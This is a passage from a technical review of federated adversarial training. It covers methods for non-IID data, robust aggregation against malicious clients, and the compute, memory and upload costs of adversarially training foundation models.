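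The proposed remedy, SFAT, changes how the server averages the clients' parameters. Clients send their adversarial loss along with their parameters, and the server gives more weight to those with the lowest loss. In a typical setting with five equally large clients, the one with the lowest loss counts 1.2 times as much as each of the others, which gives it 23% of the total weight instead of 20%. This small change raised both clean and robust accuracy. In ordinary federated training, the same reweighting lowered clean accuracy, which supports the view that adversarial training adds its own kind of heterogeneity.

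Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by widely varying amounts in different experiments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. With IID data, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 78.80% to 58.75%. With non-IID data, it reduced accuracy from 61.10% to 15.27%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Another comparison in the same paper, for which no data set is named, has almost the same IID result (57.99%) but a non-IID result of 46.84%. If that comparison also used CIFAR-10, the drop to 15.27% is largely due to the first experiment's particular settings.

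Uneven data do not always hurt adversarial training more than plain training. In *Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that moving from IID to non-IID data on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 7.1 points with plain training but only 3.4 with adversarial training. However, their networks were poorly trained to begin with, since five clients shared a fifth of the usual training images, so there was less accuracy to lose.

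### Correcting for missing and rare classes

*Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early remedy in which clients also train on perturbations that other clients generated, so that they train against a wider range of attacks than their own models would produce. Three later methods change the loss that each client minimises.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, start from the fact that a client with many leopards and few bears learns to answer "leopard" when in doubt. If 90% of its pictures show leopards and 10% bears, ordinary training teaches it to give a picture that looks equally like both odds of 9 to 1 for leopard, which means a difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 between the logits. A client with the opposite proportions learns the opposite difference. CalFAT adds the logarithm of each class's local share, π, to the logits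 f during training:

$$-\log \, \mathrm{softmax}_y\!\left( f(x+\delta) + \log \pi \right).$$

The added term already accounts for the difference of 2.2, so both clients can learn equal logits for the ambiguous picture. The final model uses f alone. Chen and colleagues proved that with enough data the clients' parameters converge to the same values under this loss and stay different under ordinary cross-entropy. The proof assumes that each client finds the best-fitting parameters and that leopards look the same in every client's data, so clients differ only in how many leopards they have.

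For a class that the client lacks, such as tiger, CalFAT sets π to a tiny constant. Because log π already makes tiger very unlikely, local training does little to lower the tiger logit, and the shared model's ability to recognize tigers survives. But CalFAT also computes its attacks from the adjusted logits, which give tiger almost no probability, so the attacks still don't target the boundary between leopards and tigers. This may be why the method improved clean accuracy far more than robustness. On CIFAR-10, compared with plain federated adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by 17.7 points, robust accuracy under PGD with 20 steps by 4.4 points, and under AutoAttack by only 0.4.

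The method of Zhang and colleagues, DBFAT, combines a weight for each image with a term that ties the client to the shared model:

$$\rho \cdot \mathrm{CE}\!\left(f_{\text{local}}(x+\delta),\, y\right) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\!\left(f_{\text{local}}(x+\delta) \,\|\, f_{\text{global}}(x)\right).$$

CE is the cross-entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the client model's prediction for the attacked image is from the shared model's prediction for the unaltered one. In the leopard example, the shared model still assigns tiger a probability of 0.30, so this term helps the client model retain its ability to recognize tigers. The constant β sets the term's weight.

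The weight ρ favours images near a decision boundary. For each image i, the client counts the PGD steps d<sub>i</sub> that it takes to cause an error, and sets

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

In a batch of four images that take 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In a batch of 100 images that take five steps on average, an image that takes one step gets a weight of 0.998 and an image that takes ten gets 0.98, which is almost the same. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the weights, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.7 points and average robust accuracy by 1.9, more than when they removed the KL term. Their implementation may scale the weights differently from the printed formula.

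FatCC, Qiao and colleagues' method, multiplies the logits, whereas CalFAT adds to them. If a class makes up a share p of the batch, its factor is α(1 − p)<sup>β</sup>, where α and β are tunable constants. With the values chosen for CIFAR-10, α = 10 and β = 5, a class that fills half the batch gets a factor of 0.31 and an absent class gets 10. A small factor also shrinks the gradient, so each update changes the scores of common classes less.

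FatCC's other component, feature contrast, does give clients information about classes they lack. Each client averages the network's internal features over its attacked images of each class and sends these averages to the server along with its parameters. The server averages them again across clients, which gives one vector G<sub>j</sub> per class, and returns the whole set. For an attacked image with features h, the client then adds the loss

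$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(h, G_y)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(h, G_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ a constant. This pulls the features of an attacked leopard towards the average leopard and away from the average tiger, even on a client that has never had a tiger. For CIFAR-10 the extra traffic is only ten vectors of 512 numbers. One average per class does not show where the class ends, though, so it is a rough substitute for real images. On CIFAR-10, calibration alone raised average robust accuracy from 18.99% to 24.13%, feature contrast alone to 23.05%, and the two together to 25.38%.

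The table compares plain federated adversarial training with each method on non-IID CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Source | Method | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, with method | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CalFAT | 46.96% | 64.69% | 22.47% | 22.91% |
| Zhu and colleagues | SFAT | 58.13% | 63.36% | 29.17% | 31.66% |
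| Zhang and colleagues | DBFAT | 15.27% | 52.24% | 8.63% | 21.20% |
| Qiao and colleagues | FatCC | 23.94% | 43.10% | 17.74% | 20.78% |

The clean accuracy of plain federated adversarial training ranges from 15% to 58%, a spread larger than any method's improvement. Differences in networks, numbers of clients and data splits evidently have a large effect on accuracy, so the methods cannot be ranked from the table. DBFAT appears to gain the most, but its baseline had nearly collapsed. Compared with AVMixup, an existing form of adversarial training that mixes images and softens their labels, it gained 4.0 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points under AutoAttack. The other three methods gained between 0.4 and 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Overall, the methods recovered much of the lost clean accuracy but added little robustness.

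All of this work used small image classifiers, and its results may not carry over to foundation models. In the Lorica experiments, a baseline that applied plain federated adversarial training to a pre-trained vision transformer performed poorly. This suggests that pre-training alone does not solve the problem, though the baseline's scores were inconsistent. Freezing the backbone limits how far clients' models can drift apart, but clients still lack images of some classes, which FedAPT tries to compensate for with prompts.

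### Rejecting malicious updates without rejecting honest ones

Zizzo and colleagues left open whether a federated system can resist malicious clients and adversarial examples at the same time. They use the term "secure aggregation" for defences in which the server examines individual updates and discards outliers. The term usually means encrypting updates so that the server sees only their sum, which would prevent the server from examining them individually.

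These rules work against crude attacks because a reversed or random update lies far from the honest ones (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*). They work best when honest updates are close together, but adversarial training on non-IID data moves honest updates apart, as Zhu and colleagues' drift measurements show. This causes two problems.

The first problem is that the server may discard updates from honest clients. If only one client has examples of tigers, its update is likely to look unusual, and a rule that rejects the update also discards what the client learned about tigers. In the example with ten clients and 100 classes, Krum would keep one update per round, from a client that has seen 10 classes and 45 of the 4,950 pairs of classes. Rules that only reduce the influence of distant updates, such as the geometric median, have the same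 problem to a lesser degree.

A wider spread among honest updates also lets attackers hide larger changes. In one attack that Zizzo and colleagues tested, the malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across the honest updates, then all send μ − 1.5σ. The server tends to keep this value because it is well within the normal range. If adversarial training doubles σ, the same attack puts each malicious value twice as far from the honest mean.

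They tried this on two rules besides Krum. The trimmed mean averages, for each parameter separately, only the values closest to the median. With 51 clients, up to 24 of them malicious, it keeps three of the 51 values. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then applies a trimmed mean to them, but it tolerates only 12 malicious clients. The attackers sent μ − σ against Bulyan. The non-malicious clients all trained adversarially.

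| Averaging rule | Malicious clients | Digits, clean | Digits, robust | Clothing, clean | Clothing, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 99.09% | 90.92% | 88.67% | 69.41% |
| Krum | 0 | 97.41% | 81.82% | 85.49% | 70.02% |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.03% | 92.82% | 85.07% | 69.07% |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 93.98% | 46.20% | 70.02% | 50.54% |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99.06% | 92.71% | 88.94% | 69.97% |
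| Bulyan | 12 | 96.57% | 79.01% | 78.09% | 60.09% |

In the idealised tests without malicious clients, the trimmed mean and Bulyan barely reduced robustness, so discarding updates is not harmful in itself. Clients in these tests had equal shares of the data and sent an update after every batch, conditions under which honest clients differ least. The tests did not cover clients that hold different classes and train for longer between updates.

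Malicious clients reduced robustness much more than clean accuracy on the digits. Under the trimmed mean, clean accuracy fell by 5 points and robust accuracy by half, so a server that checked only unaltered images could easily miss the damage. The robust accuracy of 46.20% was the best value during training, and it dropped quickly afterwards. Bulyan did better, but it was tested against half as many malicious clients and a milder attack.

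Some remedies for non-IID data would also give malicious clients new ways to attack. SFAT relies on the losses that clients report, so a malicious client could report a very low loss to gain weight in the average. FatCC's server averages the class features it receives, and a malicious client could send false ones. Both methods assume that clients are honest. Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan allow for malicious clients, but they assume that the honest ones are alike.

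## What full adversarial training costs at foundation-model size

Clients that adversarially train an entire foundation model need a lot of computation, memory, upload bandwidth, communication rounds and data. The attack loop multiplies the computation. Memory use and upload size are high because the client updates every parameter, and they would be just as high if it trained on unaltered inputs. The number of rounds and the amount of data depend on how hard it is to learn a robust model. A lighter method may therefore reduce one of these requirements without reducing the others.

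### Arithmetic

Let F be the amount of arithmetic in one forward pass over a batch, nearly all of which is matrix multiplication. A layer with weights W turns its inputs H into outputs HW. The backward pass through that layer starts from G, the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, and performs two more multiplications of the same size. GW<sup>T</sup> is the gradient for the layer's inputs, which is passed back to the previous layer, and H<sup>T</sup>G is the gradient for the weights, which the client uses for its update. Summed over all layers, each of these two multiplications takes about F, so an ordinary training step takes about 3F.

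A PGD step changes the input and leaves the weights alone. It needs a forward pass and the gradients that lead back to the input, but no weight gradients, so it costs 2F. After K attack steps, the client performs one ordinary training step on the attacked batch, and the total is

$$2KF + 3F .$$

Training software often computes the weight gradients during the attack as well, unless the programmer switches this off, and then discards them. Each attack step then costs 3F, and the total is

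$$3KF + 3F = 3(K+1)F .$$

| Attack steps (K) | Cost without weight gradients in the attack | Compared with ordinary training | Cost with weight gradients in the attack | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3F | 1 | 3F | 1 |
| 1 | 5F | 1.7 times | 6F | 2 times |
| 7 | 17F | 5.7 times | 24F | 8 times |
| 10 | 23F | 7.7 times | 33F | 11 times |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports an operation count of 27F for a real training program with ten attack steps, nine times that of an ordinary step. The attack steps account for 20F, in line with the formula. The other 7F is more than the usual 3F because the program used TRADES, a loss that also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the attacked and unaltered versions of an image. TRADES requires one forward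 pass over the unaltered images before the attack (F), then a forward and backward pass over both versions (6F).

Clients can lower the total by attacking only part of each batch. In the idealised test by Zizzo and colleagues, adversarial examples made up half of each batch. With ten attack steps, that would take 10F + 3F = 13F, a little over four times as much as an ordinary step. A client with several GPUs can divide the batch among them, but it still has to run the ten attack steps in order, because each depends on the result of the one before.

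The factor of 8 to 11 is the same for a small classifier and a foundation model, but F is far larger for the foundation model. A transformer's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. Suppose a client has 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each. Training on them once takes about 2.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations with ordinary training and 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> with adversarial training that uses ten attack steps (23F).

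How long that takes depends on the device. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists typical client hardware. The fastest device on the list, a laptop GPU, has a peak speed of 33 trillion operations per second, and the GPU of a recent phone chip reaches 2.1 trillion. At peak speed, the laptop would need 11 minutes for the ordinary pass and 81 minutes for the adversarial one. The phone would need nearly 3 hours for the first and 21 hours for the second. Real programs run well below peak speed, and neither device has enough memory for the job. The estimate also assumes that the attacker changes embeddings, and searching over tokens would take much more computation.

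Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train their most robust classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories. Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The small image classifier therefore took at least a fortieth as much computation as Llama 7B.

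The fitted rule for the compute used in adversarial training is 7,822 operations per parameter per image, about 1,300 times the six operations per parameter per token for language models. The attack accounts for only a factor of nine. The rest arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and because the rule counts operations per whole image rather than per token.

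Adversarial fine-tuning of a pre-trained model can take much less computation than this. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* includes a comparison of language models whose adversarial training took only about 0.001% as much computation as their pre-training, though the researchers had to correct some of their computation counts for a software bug. The models only sorted texts into two classes, which is easier than a chatbot's task, and they remained vulnerable to stronger attacks. Even so, the result suggests that an organisation able to pre-train such a model would easily have enough computing power for adversarial fine-tuning, but federated clients usually could not have pre-trained the model.

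### Memory and upload

To update a parameter, a client has to store more than its value. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. In mixed-precision training, the model computes with 16-bit numbers, while the optimiser works on a 32-bit copy so that small updates do not vanish in rounding. This comes to 16 bytes per parameter:

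| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |

Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB of memory. The client also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass.

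At the end of the round, the client sends its new weights to the server. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 14 GB, and the client has to download the same amount at the start of the next round it joins. The upload takes about 2 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, 19 minutes at 100 megabits and just over 3 hours at 10 megabits.

None of these figures depends on K. A client that never attacks its own data still needs 112 GB and sends 14 GB. Apart from a perturbation the size of the input, which is tiny by comparison, the attack adds only computing time. In the laptop example, it raises the computing time per pass from 11 to 81 minutes and leaves the upload time unchanged.

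*A Survey on Efficient Federated Learning Methods for Foundation Model Training* (Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues, 2024) reports that clients with models of less than a million parameters may spend as much time communicating as computing, whereas clients with large models spend most of their time computing. Adversarial training increases the share of time spent computing further. Clients that train only adapters or prompts can cut the upload by about 99% or more, but the survey's figures for these savings don't cover the computation an attack loop requires.

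#### When the attack does need more memory

Adversarial training with ten attack steps has about the same peak memory as an ordinary training step with the same batch size. The client can discard the activations of each attack step as soon as it has the gradient for the input. The final update treats the attacked image as fixed, as Danskin's theorem permits, so the client doesn't need to backpropagate through the attack steps.

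Memory use does grow when the loss compares an attacked input with its unaltered version and the client needs gradients through both. TRADES is such a loss, and Bartoldson and colleagues count it as doubling the batch. Tang and colleagues considered minimising how far an attack can shift a layer's outputs, but they rejected this objective because it requires storing the activations for both inputs and their clients had no spare memory.

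The client can often avoid the increase by splitting the batch into smaller pieces and adding up the gradients. If the loss compares against a model that stays fixed during the round, as in DBFAT, the client can compute that model's predictions for unaltered images once at the start and store only those.

Doubling a small batch increases memory use proportionally more in a small model than in a large one. Tang and colleagues estimate that training ResNet34, a convolutional network with about 21 million parameters, on 32 photographs at a time takes 1.13 GB. With 32-bit numbers, the weights, gradients and the one running average per parameter that their simpler optimiser stores take up about 0.25 GB, so activations account for more than three quarters of the total. Doubling the activations would bring the total to about 2 GB. The model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB before the client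 processes any input, and a small batch adds comparatively little.

#### Model sizes in federated research

Federated experiments have mostly used models small enough to keep these costs modest. Woisetschläger and colleagues list eight federated methods for foundation models. Only FedBERT trains the full model, which has 117 million parameters. Five others adapt models with 67 to 223 million parameters. The remaining two use models with 7 billion parameters and upload over 99% less data than full-model training would.

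The table uses the same 16 bytes of memory and 2 bytes of upload per parameter for models of different sizes. The memory figures exclude activations.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for a full update | Upload per client and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, a vision transformer common in federated tests | 85 million | 1.4 GB | 0.17 GB |
| FedBERT | 117 million | 1.9 GB | 0.23 GB |
| Largest federated language models in the 2024 survey | 7 billion | 112 GB | 14 GB |
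| Largest model in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* | 14 billion | 224 GB | 28 GB |
| Largest Qwen2.5 model | 72 billion | 1,152 GB | 144 GB |

The Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models, which includes a 72-billion-parameter model, dates from 2024, so clients have been able to download models of that size for some time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers Qwen2.5 only up to 14 billion parameters because of limited computing power, even though its experiments were not federated. The 72-billion-parameter model requires about 850 times as much memory and upload as ViT-B. Having clients adversarially train all of ViT-B therefore tests the method, but provides almost no evidence that they could do the same with a large language model.

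A smaller model saves memory but is less accurate, and adversarial training makes this trade-off worse because a robust classifier has a harder function to learn. Tang and colleagues tested federated adversarial training with 100 clients. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached a clean accuracy of 66.57%, compared with 79.74% for a network that needed five times the memory. Robust accuracy differed less, at 54.33% and 56.76%. On Caltech-256, which has larger photographs in 256 classes, the bigger network was well ahead on both measures, with 46.56% clean accuracy compared with 25.64%, and 19.76% robust accuracy compared with 13.49%.

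### Number of rounds

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) points out that adversarial training can require many passes over the data to make a model robust, whereas federated learning may use each training example only a few times. This refers to training on phones, where a server that selects a few thousand devices per round from hundreds of millions will probably never select the same phone twice. Hospitals and banks, by contrast, take part in most rounds and can go through their data as often as they like.

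A phone could in principle make many passes during its single round, but that would drain its battery. Long local training on non-IID data also makes the clients' models diverge, and adversarial training already causes more divergence than ordinary training.

*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) found that adversarial training needed more rounds to converge in a federated setting and that both clean and robust accuracy dropped further than with pooled data. Zizzo and colleagues ran 2,500 rounds in their handwritten-character experiments. A client that took part in that many rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model would upload 35 TB.

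A method that saves memory can also take more rounds. Tang and colleagues allowed 500 rounds for full adversarial training and 1,000 for the lighter methods they compared it with, several of which train only part of the network on each client. If a client updates half of the parameters but training takes twice as many rounds, the client's total upload stays the same.

These experiments do not test the situation that worried Kairouz and colleagues, in which phones take part in training only once. In Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, each of 100 clients had 500 images on average and took part in about 50 of the 500 rounds. In each of those rounds, a client trained on 30 batches of 64 images, nearly four passes over its data, so by the end it had used each image about 190 times.

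There is also evidence that repeated passes are not essential. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier entirely on synthetic images and used nearly all of them only once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, above the previous record of 71.07%. This suggests that adversarial training needs many examples, and that fresh ones work at least as well as repeated ones. A network of several hundred million phones might have enough fresh examples even if each phone contributes only once. But the comparison is limited because the synthetic images all came from the same source, while phones hold non-IID data.

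Starting from a pre-trained model may help too. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) concludes that pre-training is almost necessary for adversarial training of vision transformers, and that training for longer does not seem to make them more robust. The training was centralised, with every image available in every pass, but the results still give some reason to expect that clients adapting a foundation model will need fewer passes than clients in early federated experiments, which trained small networks from random weights.

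Tuning adds further rounds. The organisers need a schedule for the share of attacked images and a suitable perturbation budget. Kairouz and colleagues consider the budget harder to choose when nobody can inspect the data. Each setting the organisers try requires the clients to carry out another training run.

### Data

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for the best classifiers to get close to 100% accuracy with ordinary training. Robust accuracy has required far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier trained on 500 million images, counting some repeats, which is 10,000 times the size of the original training set. Nearly all of them were synthetic. The classifier reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the earlier record-holders, which had used up to 50 million synthetic images.

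They also fitted scaling laws to more than 200 training runs to predict the effect of further scaling. With good data, it is most efficient to increase the numbers of parameters and images at about the same rate. Reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024. Accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, apparently because an attack with a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes such a small image so much that people no longer recognise what it originally showed. These laws come from one type of convolutional network trained from scratch on one data set, so they cannot be used to calculate how many scans a group of hospitals would need.

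Under these laws, a model half the optimal size can reach the same result with only about 10% more computation. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images, so the smaller model has to train on about 2.2 times as many images. That would suit a data centre with a good image generator, but a client short of both memory and data would save memory only by using more data.

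Clients could generate their own synthetic data, but a generator for chest scans has to be trained on chest scans, and the hospitals cannot pool theirs. They would need to find a suitable public generator or train one together, which would add another federated project.

The earlier finding that larger language models need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness seems to contradict the scaling laws, partly because the researchers held different things constant. A larger model may need fewer examples to reach a fixed level of robustness, while the best use of a growing computing budget still includes more data. The language models had also been pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 texts and then added adversarial training in rounds of 1,000 examples, quantities that a bank or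 a hospital could well have. For a client adapting a foundation model, this is a more relevant precedent than training on 500 million synthetic pictures, though only for simple classification.

### Which clients can afford it

Phones cannot fully train a model with 7 billion parameters, even without adversarial examples. The phone chip that Tang and colleagues list has 8 GB of memory, but the weights alone take up 14 GB at 16 bits. The researchers also assume that other applications leave at most a fifth of a device's memory free, which is 1.6 GB on the phone. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 100 million parameters. ViT-B would just fit, with hardly any room for activations.

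Computation is a lesser obstacle at that size. ViT-B/16 processes a 224 × 224 image as 196 patches, so a forward pass takes about 33 billion operations. At peak speed, the phone would need 48 seconds for an ordinary pass over 1,000 images and 6 minutes for an adversarial pass with ten attack steps. A phone that charges overnight could manage this for a few rounds.

Laptops and desktops with a 16 GB GPU can hold the training state of at most a billion parameters. Adversarial training of a vision transformer like ViT-B is slow but feasible on such a machine. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the client could move data between GPU and disk, but the transfers cause long delays, and the attack loop repeats them at every step. The newest devices on the list are from 2023. Machines with more than 112 GB of memory exist, including a few laptops, but the organisers of a federation cannot count on every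 client having one.

Full adversarial training is demanding but feasible for hospitals, banks and companies with data-centre hardware. Two GPUs with 80 GB each can hold the 112 GB and leave 48 GB for activations, and a fast connection transfers 14 GB in minutes. A project that takes a day with ordinary training takes 8 to 11 days with adversarial training, or needs proportionally more GPUs. The server also has to wait for the slowest participant's update. If one hospital takes an hour longer than the others in ordinary training, it will take about 8 to 11 hours longer in adversarial training, leaving the others' machines idle.

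A federation might therefore ask only its well-equipped members to train adversarially. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *FADE* with 100 clients and small convolutional networks. When all clients trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the shared model had a robust accuracy of 33.27% and a clean accuracy of 64.73%. When only 20% did and the rest trained normally, clean accuracy rose to 74.77%, but robust accuracy fell to 19.22%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 66.93% to 48.61%. The updates from ordinary training evidently undid much of the robustness gained by the other clients. Leaving out the less well-equipped clients would prevent this, but the federation would lose their data, and access to such data is often the reason for setting up a federation.

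## Cheaper ways to train the whole network

To train every parameter adversarially with fewer resources, clients can take fewer attack steps, which saves computation, or train one part of the network at a time, which saves memory. Alternatively, only the well-equipped clients train adversarially, and the server transfers some of their robustness to the rest.

### Reusing the backward pass

In each attack step, PGD uses only the gradient for the input, although the same backward pass can also supply the gradients for the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, introduced a method that uses both. The trainer keeps the same batch for K steps in a row, and each step goes like this:

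1. Run the attacked batch through the model, forward and backward.
2. Move the perturbation along the input gradient and pull it back inside the budget.
3. Update the model with the weight gradients from the same pass.

Each step takes 3F of compute, the same as an ordinary training step. With K = 8, a batch takes 24F and yields eight model updates, whereas eight-step PGD takes 19F and yields one. To keep total compute at the level of ordinary training, the trainer goes through the data an eighth as often, for example ten times instead of 80.

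Shafahi and colleagues reported that their method made models about as robust as PGD training did on CIFAR-10, and that it was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. They used four GPUs for two days to train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and it kept 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used the same method to train its robust models.

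The weakness of replaying a batch is that the model changes after every step of the attack, so the perturbation never takes two steps against the same model. Replaying also updates the model several times in a row on the same few images, which could pull clients' models further apart in a federation.

In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested free adversarial training across 50 clients with digit images from five sources. When all clients used it with FedAvg, the shared model had 47.1% robust accuracy and 63.6% clean accuracy. For about the same total computation, a fifth of the clients in three of the five sources could train with seven-step PGD while the rest trained normally. That gave 44.9% robust accuracy, about 2 points lower, and 85.6% clean accuracy, 22 points higher.

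A related method, You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), reduces the computation within each attack. It computes the gradient at the output of the first layer once, then reuses it for several attack steps that run through the first layer only, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. This suits convolutional networks better than vision transformers, whose first layer multiplies each image patch by a matrix. The gradient through such a layer does not depend on the image, so every step that reuses the stored gradient would move the pixels in the same direction. To avoid this, the trainer would have to treat the first attention block as part of the first layer, which adds computation to each of those steps.

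### Training with a single attack step

FGSM, the one-step attack, is the cheapest way to generate adversarial examples, but Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained on it showed no robustness to PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) revived it with a random start. The perturbation is

$$\delta = \Pi\left(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right),$$

where η is a random change of up to ε per pixel value, α is 1.25ε, and Π cuts off whatever exceeds the budget. With a budget of 8, the step is 10. If a value starts at −6 and its gradient is positive, it ends at 4. If it starts at 3, it would reach 13, and the projection cuts it to 8.

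With one attack step, adversarial training takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary training. The laptop that took 81 minutes for one adversarial pass over 1,000 texts with ten attack steps would take about 18 minutes with one.

#### Why robustness collapses

Single-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes training that goes well for a while, until the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. The model still does well on the one-step examples it trains on, so the failure doesn't show in the training loss.

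A one-step attack relies on the loss rising linearly, and most of its changes are as large as the budget allows. Training can therefore lower the loss on these attacks by curving the loss surface. Suppose the loss for an image is 0.2 without an attack, 3.0 halfway along the attack direction and 0.1 at the end. Training uses only the 0.1, while PGD, which takes small steps, reaches the point where the loss is 3.0.

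*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found an early sign of this distortion. Shortly before the collapse, a few attacked images have a lower loss than the originals, even though the attack is supposed to raise it.

A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that with a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training. According to the paper, a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a straight line fits the loss better over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM moves every value by the full ε, so its perturbation has a Euclidean length of ε√d for d input values. A random start leaves some values short of the limit, which reduces the typical length by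 about 11% with a step of 1.25ε.

This matters for foundation models because they use larger images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a perturbation of length 1.7. On a 224 × 224 image, a budget of 1/255 allows a length of 1.5, and 4/255 allows 6.1. If length is the deciding factor, a small budget per pixel does not make single-step training safe on large images. However, the curvature of the loss also matters, and it differs between models.

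#### Known fixes

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to use a smaller FGSM step. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), plain FGSM training with a step of 4/255 did not collapse, but a smaller step also weakens the attack used during training.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* instead penalizes differences in direction between the input gradient at an image and the one at a randomly perturbed copy. This keeps the loss close to linear around each image, but training on the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which uses up part of the time saved.

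*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization* starts each attack from stored perturbations instead of random noise. Storing one perturbation for each of 1,000 large images takes a client 150 MB at one byte per value. A hospital that takes part in hundreds of rounds can reuse its earlier perturbations, but a phone that joins once has few to start from.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness* penalises the abnormal examples directly and reports that this eliminates the collapse at negligible extra cost.

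Researchers are still working on the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) links it to backdoors, hidden triggers that a network has learned to respond to. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the weights.

Transformers may be less prone to it. *SORA* (2026) applied single-step methods to ViT-Small, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of small medical images. Its measure of distortion, where 1 means almost none, stayed close to 1 for the transformer but could fall to about 0.7 for convolutional ResNets, which agrees with earlier findings. But the experiments are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large pre-trained model, because they used small data sets, on which convolutional networks usually beat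 transformers, and left out ImageNet for lack of computing power.

Federated training would also make a collapse harder to notice. The server has no images to run PGD on, so clients would have to test their own models and report the results. If one client's model collapsed during local training, the server could average it into the shared model before anyone tested it.

### One module at a time

Using fewer attack steps doesn't reduce the memory a client needs. A client without enough memory can still train the whole network by memory swapping, moving weights, optimiser data and activations between its working memory and slower storage, but the attack loop makes this very slow. The phone in Tang and colleagues' hardware list reads 1.5 GB per second from storage. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of weights, and each attack step must read them twice, once for the forward pass and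 once for the backward pass, which takes about 19 seconds. For ten attack steps on one batch, reading the weights alone would take about three minutes.

A smaller network avoids swapping but is less accurate, as Tang and colleagues' comparison of network sizes showed. Having each client train a thinned-out version of the larger network did not help. FedRolex, which takes this approach, brought their larger CIFAR-10 network, VGG16, to only 67.14% clean and 54.13% robust accuracy, about the same as the small network's 66.57% and 54.33%.

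#### FADE

Tang and colleagues divided the network differently in FADE, the forerunner of FedProphet. They split it into modules of consecutive layers and gave each module a small output layer, or early exit, that predicts the class from the module's features. A client can therefore train a module without running the layers after it. In every round, each client picks one module at random and trains it adversarially. Clients with better hardware can use larger modules or the whole network.

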